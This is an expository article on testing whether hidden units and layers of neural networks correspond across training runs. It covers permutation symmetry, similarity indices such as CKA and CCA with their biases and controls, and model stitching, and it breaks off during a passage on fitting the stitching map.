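# Testing whether hidden units correspond across training runs: permutation symmetry, model stitching, weight matching and similarity indices

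## What it would mean for a hidden unit to recur in another training run

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, the input (such as the pixel values of an image) passes through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces the answer. The layers before it are hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, the counterpart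 of a unit is a channel, the output of one filter.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error, or loss, on a small batch of examples. A number called the seed initializes the random number generator, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A run is one training from one seed. Two runs with different seeds end with quite different weights but tend to perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and got accuracies of 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 per cent.

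Such networks may not agree as closely on the inside. Suppose someone finds that unit 17 of the third layer in one network is active on pictures of dogs. Whether a network trained from another seed also has a dog unit is a hard question that needs experiments. If it does have one, by default it would be unit 17 only by luck, because of a symmetry in the way networks are built.

### Reordering the units of a layer

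Write W for the matrix of weights coming into a hidden layer, with one row per unit, b for the biases, and σ for the nonlinear function. On an input x the layer's activations are z = σ(Wx + b), and the next layer multiplies z by its own weight matrix, V. Now take a permutation matrix P, a square matrix of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and each column. Multiplying a list by P reorders the list and does nothing else. Since σ acts on each unit separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pu) = Pσ(u). So replace the layer's parameters with

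W′ = PW, b′ = Pb,

and its activations become Pz, the same numbers in a new order. The next layer would now attach its weights to the wrong units, so reorder its columns to match, V′ = VPᵀ, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and undoes it. Then V′Pz = VPᵀPz = Vz. Everything downstream receives exactly what it received before, on every possible input.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the derivation in this form. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits the original observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

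Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its output. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, no biases and one output. The first unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 3, and the second has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 1. On the input (1, 1), the activations are 1 and 2, so the output is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. If the units swap places and keep their weights, the activations become 2 and 1, and the output is still 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. Swapping only the incoming weights would give 3·2 + 1·1 = 7, so the outgoing weights have to move too. The original and reordered networks agree on every input, but comparing them index by index might well suggest that they have nothing in common, because the first unit responds only to the first input in one network and only to the second input in the other.

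A hidden layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 10^1166. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the counts for the layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate about 10^3498 orderings for a three-layer perceptron of width 512, 10^35160 for the image classifier VGG16, and 10^55109 for another, ResNet50. For comparison, they quote an upper estimate of about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Trying every ordering is therefore impossible, and practical methods such as weight matching avoid the search by scoring pairs of units.

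Input and output units correspond by position across training runs, but hidden units need not. The first input is pixel 1 in every run, and the training labels fix which output stands for "dog".

Permutation symmetry guarantees that a trained network has an astronomical number of exact copies, but not that a second run ends anywhere near one of them. It does not imply that independent runs often converge to permuted copies of one solution, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) write in passing in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Two runs might learn different units altogether, even in very small networks. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Different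 random starts led to six distinct solutions in two families. The two families solve the task with different functions, and reordering the units cannot turn one function into the other.

### Rescaling and splitting units

ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. For any positive number c, ReLU(cu) = c·ReLU(u), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c has no effect on the output. In the example, halving the second unit's incoming weights to (0, 1) and doubling its outgoing weight to 2 keeps the output on (1, 1) at 3·1 + 2·1 = 5. A counterpart in another run may therefore be the same unit at a different scale. Li and colleagues compared units by correlation because correlation ignores scale.

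How much hidden units can be transformed without changing the network's output depends on the nonlinear function. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out, for a range of functions, which invertible linear maps applied before the function can be replaced by invertible linear maps applied after it. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations qualify. For ReLU, permutations combined with positive rescalings do. With no nonlinear function, any invertible matrix qualifies, so individual units have no special standing. They could be replaced with any invertible mixtures of themselves, and the next layer's weights could be adjusted to keep the output the same. For tanh, Zhao and colleagues note that sign flips take the place of rescalings, so a unit can reappear as its own negative.

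Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) to measure how much accuracy the network recovered. The remaining loss of accuracy was much smaller after a random reordering and rescaling of the layer's activations than after a random rotation. Later layers can compensate for a reordering by changing their own weights, but if a rotation is applied before the ReLU, no linear change after the ReLU can undo it on all inputs.

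For ReLU networks, Deng and colleagues proved that any quasianalytic map that acts on the whole space of weights and preserves the function of every network is a combination of reordering and positive rescaling. (A quasianalytic map is, roughly, one so smooth that its behaviour around a single point determines it everywhere.) A search for counterparts therefore doesn't need to allow for any other symmetries of this kind. Particular networks can still have extra freedom. In an example from the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a unit with incoming weight 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no positive rescaling connects the two settings.

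Splitting causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the first unit of the example, with outgoing weight 3, is replaced by two units that both have incoming weights (1, 0), one with outgoing weight 1 and the other with outgoing weight 2. The network still computes the same function, but a one-to-one pairing with the original must now leave one copy unmatched or pair it with an unrelated unit. Theiss and colleagues showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling the layer's activations. Li and colleagues had suspected something similar in their ImageNet networks. They suggested that if one run uses six units for human faces and another uses five, a strict pairing will find good partners for five of the six and a nearly unrelated one for the sixth.

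### Why the index carries no information

Training does not favor any particular order of a network's units. It does not, for example, tend to put edge detectors first. This doesn't follow just from the fact that the units could be in any order, so it needs a separate, short argument. *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents that argument as a theorem about exchangeability, the property that a set of random quantities has the same joint probability in every order.

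The usual initialization methods draw a layer's weights independently from one distribution, so before training every ordering of its units is equally probable. A training step G then moves each weight slightly down the gradient of the loss. Reordering the units leaves the loss unchanged, and the gradient for a unit's weights depends on those weights and the rest of the network, not on the unit's number. Stepping and then reordering therefore gives the same result as reordering and then stepping, so G(Pw) = PG(w), where w is the network's weights and P reorders the units. The same is true for any number of steps. If units 17 and 40 were swapped before training and the network was trained on the same batches in the same order, the result would be the same network with those two units swapped. The two final networks are equally probable because their starting points were.

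The conclusion also holds for some optimisers other than plain gradient descent. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018), which calls the index "an arbitrary labeling", covers Adam and RMSprop, two popular refinements of gradient descent. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) extends the result to momentum and Adam, but expresses doubt that it holds for newer, learned optimisers such as VeLO. In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) state the general condition that reordering the units must not affect the initial distribution, the loss at each step or the stopping rule. A training scheme that always switched off unit 17 at step 100 would violate this condition.

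The units of a trained network can differ from one another in any way, but a unit's index is unrelated to the job it does. This gives a baseline for later tests. Even if two runs learned exactly the same 512 distinct units, the order of one relative to the other would be a uniformly random shuffle. The chance that a given unit has the same index in both runs would be 1 in 512, so the expected number of matches would be one, as it is for any width. One match between two runs is therefore no evidence that index and job are linked.

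The argument assumes that the networks start from separate random weights. Two networks that start from the same initial weights, or two fine-tuned copies of one trained network, begin with the same unit ordering and may well keep it, so it is no surprise if their units match by index. The argument also assumes that the architecture makes the hidden units of a layer interchangeable. Some designs break this on purpose, for example by freezing certain weights at values that differ from unit to unit. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study when such a design leads to what they call neuron identifiability, the consistent assignment of the same feature to the same unit across seeds.

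### Grades of claim

"The same unit appears in both runs" can mean several things, and the tests differ in which of these meanings they can support. To define the meanings exactly, we show both networks the same inputs and record the activations of one hidden layer from each in a table, A for the first run and B for the second, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. We then subtract each column's average to remove constant offsets.

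| Claim | What must hold | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same index | Column 17 of B matches column 17 of A, up to a positive factor | The unit's scale |
| Same unit after reordering and rescaling | B ≈ APD, with P a permutation and D a diagonal matrix of positive factors | The index too |
| Same small group of units | B ≈ AM, where M mixes units only within groups of a few | How each group divides its work |
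| Same linear span | B ≈ AM for some invertible M | Which directions are single units, and how large each direction is |
| Same geometry of inputs | BBᵀ ≈ AAᵀ up to one overall factor: inputs that are close together in A are close together in B | Any rotation of the activations |
| Same usefulness to later layers | The second network's later layers still work when a simple map supplies them with A | Whatever those layers ignore |

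These claims are ordered from strongest to weakest in what they imply about single units. Li and colleagues drew several of these distinctions in 2015, using separate methods for one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many matches. They found that some units had near-perfect matches in another run, and that several networks shared low-dimensional subspaces even though the individual units spanning them differed.

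A toy case shows that models can share many features without having closely matching units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random seed. Each has to represent more features than it has units, so each feature spreads over several units. The models shared many features, but almost every unit's best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. In the models with 16 and 32 units, agreement rose considerably after the features were separated by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned directions. In the models with 8 units, agreement fell, perhaps because the two seeds had fewer features in common.

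The six claims are not strictly ordered by strength, because exactly equal geometry is a stricter demand than equal span. Equal geometry permits only rotations, reflections and one overall change of scale, while equal span permits any invertible mixing. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges these families of transformations in such a hierarchy. Geometry is lower in the table because nobody observes it exactly. Researchers get a score based on distances between inputs, which depend mainly on the few directions in which activations vary most (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*). The score can therefore be high even when many directions with less variation are unaccounted for.

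Matching units also don't guarantee matching geometry once rescaling is allowed. In the two-unit network, the hidden activations for the input (1, 1) lie at distance 1 from those for (0, 1) and at distance 2 from those for (1, 0). Dividing the second unit's incoming weights by four and multiplying its outgoing weight by four leaves the function unchanged, and the units are the same apart from scale. But the distances are now 1 and 0.5, so the nearest neighbour of (1, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Theiss and colleagues found a stronger form of this effect, in which networks with more units than they need can compute exactly the same function while their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. A low geometry score is therefore weak evidence that units have no counterparts.

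Everyday claims about networks correspond to different rows of the table. "Both networks represent dogs" may require only a shared span, or even just usefulness to later layers. "Every run grows a dog unit" requires the same unit to appear in each run after reordering. "The concept of a dog has a fixed position in this layer" requires the top row, the same index, across many independent seeds, because one pair of runs can match by chance. Most measures of similarity between layers cannot test that last claim because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, researchers usually assume the numbering of units is arbitrary and design their measures to ignore it. Such a measure returns the same score whether the dog unit is number 17 in both networks or number 17 in one and 400 in the other.

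## Scoring whole layers with CCA, SVCCA and CKA

Most comparisons of two runs begin with a similarity index, a single number that measures how alike two layers are. Computing one takes a few lines of code and doesn't require extra training or matching individual units between the runs.

The formula for each index is applied to the centred tables A and B, which are filled as before by running both networks on the same n inputs in the same order. Each row is an input and each column is a unit.

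A channel in a convolutional layer has a separate value at every position in an image, so the first step is to choose how to arrange these values in a table. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two layouts. For the same layer in two runs, each position in each image can be a row, and each channel is a column. For layers at different depths, whose positions don't line up, each image is a row, and each channel at each position is a column. The second layout can produce tens of thousands of columns, and a table with more columns than rows distorts most indices.

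### The formulas

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that have the highest correlation with each other, ρ₁. It then finds the best pair among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, and repeats this until it has p pairs, where p is the number of units in the smaller layer. Researchers usually summarize the correlations by their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, though some average the squares instead.

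If B is any invertible linear mixture of A's units, every one of these correlations is 1, so CCA measures how much of their linear span two layers share. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any index unaffected by such mixing gives the same result for every layer with at least as many linearly independent units as there are inputs. Suppose two unrelated layers have 512 units each and the test uses 500 images. If 500 of the units in each layer are linearly independent, weighted sums of them can reproduce any list of 500 numbers, so every CCA correlation is 1 even though the layers are unrelated.

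SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, discards each layer's low-variance directions before running CCA. It uses a singular value decomposition to rank the directions by how much the activations vary along them, then keeps enough of the top ones to account for 99 per cent of the variance, on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise. The SVCCA score is the average of the canonical correlations between the two layers' remaining directions.

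Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed a gentler remedy in 2018, projection-weighted CCA or PWCCA. It keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the first layer's activations:

PWCCA = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, aⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in A, aⱼ is the column for A's unit j, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, involves no search for matching directions. Kornblith and colleagues define it as

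CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of A and every unit of B. It also equals the dot product of AAᵀ and BBᵀ, the two n-by-n tables that list how similar each input is to every other input according to each network. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between those two tables. It is 1 when they are the same up to an overall factor, which is the "same geometry" row of the table of claims.

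A variant of linear CKA replaces the dot products between inputs with a radial basis function (RBF), exp(−distance²/2σ²). A small σ emphasises close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and linear CKA became the usual choice.

CKA and CCA can disagree widely because CKA weights each direction by its variance. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the principal directions of A and the variances along them, and vⱼ and μⱼ the same for B. Then

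CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Mean squared CCA uses the same sum of squared dot products without the λs and μs. Suppose each layer has one direction with variance 50 and 99 directions with variance 1, and the two layers share only the strong direction. Mean squared CCA is 1/100. CKA is 2500/2599, or 0.96, which is close to its maximum even though about two thirds of the variance in each layer lies in directions with no counterpart in the other.

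Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, revived an older alternative, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates A to fit B as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, so 0 means a perfect fit.

| Index | Formula | Changes to a layer's units that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Σρᵢ/p | Any invertible mixing |
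| SVCCA | The same mean, over the strongest directions | Any rotation or reflection, one overall scale, and other invertible mixing if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA | Σαᵢρᵢ/Σαᵢ | Any invertible mixing in B. In A, only reordering, sign flips and one overall scale |
| Linear CKA | ‖BᵀA‖²/(‖AᵀA‖·‖BᵀB‖) | Any rotation or reflection, and one overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | Smallest ‖B − AR‖² over all rotations and reflections R | Any rotation or reflection, and one overall scale if both tables first have norm 1 |

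Reordering the units is a special case of rotation and reflection, so none of these scores depends on the order of the columns.

### A perfect score without matching units

Suppose a layer has two units and its centred activations on four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second network's activations are the same four points rotated by 45 degrees: (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both AᵀA and BᵀB are twice the identity matrix, with norm 2√2 each, so the denominator of CKA is 8. The four entries of BᵀA are all ±√2, so the numerator, the sum of their squares, is also 8. CKA is therefore exactly 1, both canonical correlations are 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

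Yet each unit of A correlates with each unit of B at only 0.71 or −0.71. A's first unit does a different job from B's first unit. It separates the first input from the second and gives the other two the same value in between, while B's puts the first and fourth inputs on one side and the second and third on the other. The example also works for ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, because adding 1 to A's activations and 0.71 to B's makes every value zero or more, and centring removes those constants.

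The gap grows with the width of the layer. Suppose a layer has 256 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and the same layer in a second network is a rotated copy of it. The rotation matrix is a 256 × 256 Hadamard matrix divided by 16, so its entries are all 1/16 or −1/16. CKA between the two layers is still 1, but each unit in one has a correlation of 1/16 or −1/16 with every unit in the other, and so accounts for only 1/256 of its variance.

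CKA can also fall below 1 when the units match perfectly, because rescaling a unit changes the layer's geometry. In the earlier two-unit network, multiplying A's second unit by 4 lowers CKA with the original to 17/(√2·√257), about 0.75, though every unit still has a partner with a correlation of exactly 1.

These constructed cases show only what is possible at a given score. Raghu and colleagues report a real case that looks similar, but it can't separate a rotation of the units from a reordering. They trained two small networks from different seeds to fit four simple curves, and plotted the activations of the most active units in the last hidden layer of each. These plots looked quite different, while the leading SVCCA directions, plotted the same way, were nearly identical up to sign. The most active units of one network need not be the counterparts of the most active units of the other,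 so the first plots could differ even if both layers had the same units in a different order.

Better evidence that shared directions spread over several units comes from their image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, keeping only the top 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of them. Keeping even 100 well-chosen units instead gave lower accuracy than keeping the first 20 directions. They inferred that each of those directions involves five or more units on average.

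### Finding the corresponding layer in a second run

Kornblith and colleagues made the case for CKA in 2019 with a simple check. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from a different seed. For each layer of one copy, leaving out the output layer, they found the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score. With a good index, this should be the layer at the same depth.

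| Index | Corresponding layer found (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3 |

The CCA family did roughly as well as guessing or worse, since picking one of nine layers at random would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. Changing SVCCA's 99 per cent threshold did not help.

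The result was less one-sided for transformers, so CCA's poor performance on the image classifiers doesn't carry over to every network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on ten translation models, each with 12 encoder sublayers of the same width, and every index did far better than chance. Depending on where in a sublayer they recorded the activations, linear CKA found the right sublayer between 74 and 96 per cent of the time and PWCCA between 87 and 96 per cent.

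Success on this check shows only that the layers of two runs match by depth. That would be true even if two fifth layers shared just a few strong directions that the fourth and sixth layers lacked. Kornblith and colleagues' own analysis suggests something similar. In the 64-unit last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, two runs shared a space of about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

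### Outlying inputs

A few extreme inputs can change CKA drastically. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when someone copies a table of activations and moves some of its rows a long way in one direction. If only one row moves, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / mean ‖x‖²) · √D

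as the distance grows. Here x is the moved row before the move, and D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the activations effectively occupy. For 10,000 inputs, a row of ordinary length and D = 25, the limit is about 0.0005, although 9,999 of the 10,000 rows are identical. The reason is that one huge displacement ends up accounting for nearly all the variance in the copy, and CKA then measures how far the original geometry consists of setting that single input apart from the rest.

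A single point has to move very far to lower CKA much, but a smaller shift is enough if a whole class moves. Davari and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network's activations on 10,000 images and shifted one class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell quickly towards zero, although the same linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

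Davari and colleagues also showed that CKA can be high for networks with little in common. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between the early layers was relatively high, though their filters looked nothing alike. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the effect of training on CKA seems to depend on the layer and the architecture.

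Davari and colleagues then trained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of scores between all pairs of its own layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to 85.5 per cent when they raised all the scores, and to 85.4 per cent when they lowered them all. They also produced maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a sword. In a network whose scores they had raised, they found that training had pushed part of a single class far away from everything else.

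Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may never arise in many applications. But outlying inputs do occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant inputs produced large blocks of similar-looking layers in high-capacity networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures based on the order of distances instead of their size. It tests them on pairs of tables in which 98 per cent of the rows are identical, and derives limits on how much outliers can distort the scores. These limits depend only on the proportion of outliers.

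### Agreement with what a layer can do

Ding and colleagues asked whether the indices respond to differences that matter and not to others, and reasoned that changing the seed should matter little. In pairs of BERT language models trained from different seeds, PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between one model's seventh layer and any other layer of that model. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart. The PWCCA result is consistent with its good results on Kornblith and colleagues' translation models, because that test compared layers only across networks. A new seed can add a large distance to every such comparison without changing which layer is nearest.

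They also deleted a layer's principal directions, starting with the weakest, until the score changed by more than the difference between two seeds. As they did so, they tracked the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the layer's activations. The probe started at 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Index | Directions deleted before the score passes the seed difference | Probe accuracy by then |
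|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Procrustes | About 85 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Linear CKA | 97 per cent | 63 per cent |

Removing all but about 23 of the layer's 768 directions hardly changes CKA, so CKA cannot show that two runs share the removed directions.

PWCCA detected the deletions soonest, even though it gives a large distance between networks trained from different seeds and a deletion must exceed that distance to be detected. It is clearly sensitive to weak directions, which may also be why it responds so strongly to the seed.

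Ding and colleagues then ran a larger set of tests. In each test, they took many versions of a layer and measured how much each differed from a reference version in probe accuracy or in accuracy on unusual data. They checked whether the index ranked the versions in the same order as these differences did. Procrustes did consistently well, while CCA and CKA each did poorly on some tests. On one set of models, no index predicted the differences in accuracy better than chance.

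Both this work and Kornblith and colleagues' check assume that runs from different seeds are alike inside. That is a reasonable way to choose among indices, but the assumption is close to what a search for counterparts is meant to test. An index that passes because its design favours agreement between seeds can't be independent proof of that agreement.

### Many units and few inputs

CKA is also biased upward when a layer has many units and the test uses few inputs. Random points all lie at about the same distance from one another when the space has far more dimensions than there are points. Two unrelated layers then produce nearly the same table of similarities between inputs, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the cosine between the tables is high.

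*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives the size of the effect. For two independent layers, each with d uncorrelated units of variance 1, the squared norm of the covariance between them over n inputs averages d²/(n − 1) rather than zero. Dividing by the norms of the layers' own covariances gives a chance level for CKA of roughly d/(n + d). With 512 units, that is about 0.05 for 10,000 inputs, 0.5 for 512 inputs and 0.89 for 64 inputs. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, and something closer to the participation ratio replaces d in the formula.

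CKA's bias remains even when the layers really are similar. Gröger and colleagues give an example in which the true CKA is ρ², for any ρ between 0 and 1, but the measured value approaches 1 as the layers widen and the number of inputs stays fixed. The CCA measures respond differently to width. For unrelated layers, mean CCA peaks when there are about as many units as inputs, and PWCCA climbs towards its maximum as the layers widen beyond that point. SVCCA changes little with width if it first cuts both layers to a fixed small number of directions.

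Their remedy, null calibration, estimates the chance level by shuffling. Keep A as it is and put the rows of B in random order, so that A's activations on one image sit beside B's activations on another. Each layer keeps its own variances and correlations, and only the link between the two is gone. Compute the index, repeat at least 200 times, and take the 95th percentile of all the scores, including the real one, as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

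(score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The shuffle has to act on the rows, because shuffling the columns, which are the units, would leave CKA unchanged.

Searching for the best match adds another bias, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the result is the maximum over all pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of B and recompute the maximum for each shuffle.

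They used this to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that networks converge on a common model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 captioned images, with up to eight times as many units as inputs. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic increase with size. The correlation for the Procrustes measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a score based on how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

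The trend in the global scores mostly disappeared, but all 204 pairings remained more similar than chance on both the global and the neighbourhood measures. The study did not compare runs trained from different seeds. Two runs of one architecture have equal widths, so the bias can't make one run look larger or more advanced than the other. It can still make their similarity look too high and make a wide layer seem more reproducible than a narrow one.

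### Choosing inputs, estimators and controls

The number of inputs should be many times the number of columns. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) increased the number of ImageNet images per class from 1 to 40 and found that most versions of CKA stabilized at 10 per class, or 10,000 images. RBF CKA with a narrow σ needed more. A stable value can still be biased for a very wide layer, so the ratio of inputs to columns still needs checking.

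A debiased estimator removes most of the remaining inflation. Let K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ, set the diagonals of both to zero, and compute

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where 1 is a column of ones and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K)·H(L, L)). Unrelated layers score around zero, and slightly negative values are normal. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the range becomes −1 to 1 where the standard version runs from 0 to 1. Gröger and colleagues found that their shuffling procedure gives nearly the same values. Debiasing does not correct for picking the best of many layer pairs, though, and in their experiment debiased CKA still rose with model ability, at a correlation of 0.65, until they calibrated the maximum.

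Memory limits are rarely a reason to use few inputs. For a layer of a few hundred units, AᵀA, BᵀB and BᵀA are small matrices that can be summed batch by batch. For wider layers, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages the terms of CKA over small batches. Those terms should come from the debiased formula, since the bias is larger when a batch has few inputs relative to the number of units.

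The shuffled control should accompany any reported score. If the rows are positions within images or words within sentences, the shuffle has to keep each image or sentence together, because rows from the same source resemble one another. This control rules out only the complete absence of a relation, so two networks that both respond to brightness would pass. An untrained network of the same architecture is a stricter control because it shows how much of the score comes from the inputs and architecture alone. Recomputing the score without the few inputs that have the largest activations also helps, as does reporting Procrustes or CCA beside CKA. A wide gap between CKA and either of the others suggests that a few strong directions are responsible for the CKA score.

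With those precautions, a high CKA or a small Procrustes distance supports the claim that two layers represent the inputs with the same geometry, mainly along the directions of greatest variance. A high CCA or SVCCA score supports the claim that the layers have the same linear span, though SVCCA tests only the directions it keeps. Even a perfect score on any of these measures doesn't support a claim about single units or small groups of them, because the rotated layer of 256 units would score the same as an exact copy. Such a claim needs a score that depends on individual units. A high score also doesn't establish that one network's later layers could work with the other's activations, because those layers may rely on weak directions that hardly affect CKA. Testing that requires connecting the two networks with a stitching layer and measuring the combined network's performance.

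## Joining two half-networks with a stitching layer

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable map called a stitching layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train two networks from different seeds and freeze all their weights.
2. Choose a layer ℓ at which to cut. Keep the sender's layers up to and including ℓ, and the receiver's layers after ℓ.
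3. Insert an affine map between them, which turns the sender's activations a into aM + c, where M is a matrix and c a list of constants.
4. Fit M and c on the training data and change nothing else.
5. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on test data and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy.

In a convolutional network, the map is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels using the same M and c at every position in the image. In a transformer, it acts the same way on each token, a piece of text or image that the network processes as one item.

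Researchers commonly report the result as a stitching penalty or as relative accuracy. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. Relative accuracy is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. If the receiver's accuracy is 93 per cent and the stitched network's is 90 per cent, the penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is about 97 per cent.

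A map is necessary even if the two networks differ only in the order of their units. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) left out the map when stitching pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different seeds. They measured the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the stitched network's predicted probabilities move away from the receiver's. Averaged over all cuts, it was 6.99 for one architecture and 4.69 for another, compared with 2.30 for giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent.

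The map also has to be simple, or it could do the receiver's computation itself. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all of the receiver's later layers can give good results even when the sender is untrained. An affine map can rotate, stretch, mix and shift activations, but it can't transform them nonlinearly. Even so, an affine map between two layers of 512 units has 262,656 adjustable numbers.

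### Two ways to fit the map

Write f≤ℓ(x) for the sender's activations at layer ℓ on input x, and g>ℓ for the rest of the receiver. Task-loss matching chooses the map that makes the stitched network best at its task:

minimise Σᵢ L(g>ℓ(f≤ℓ(xᵢ)M + c), yᵢ) over M and c,

where yᵢ is the correct label for input xᵢ and L is the usual training loss. The gradients pass back through the frozen receiver, so the fit takes account of how the later layers respond. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used the receiver's own output probabilities as targets in place of the labels, and found that the choice made little difference.

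Direct matching ignores both the labels and the later layers. It makes the mapped activations as close as possible to those the receiver would have produced itself. With A and B as the centred tables of sender and receiver activations, it solves

minimise ‖AM − B‖² over M, which gives M = A⁺B.

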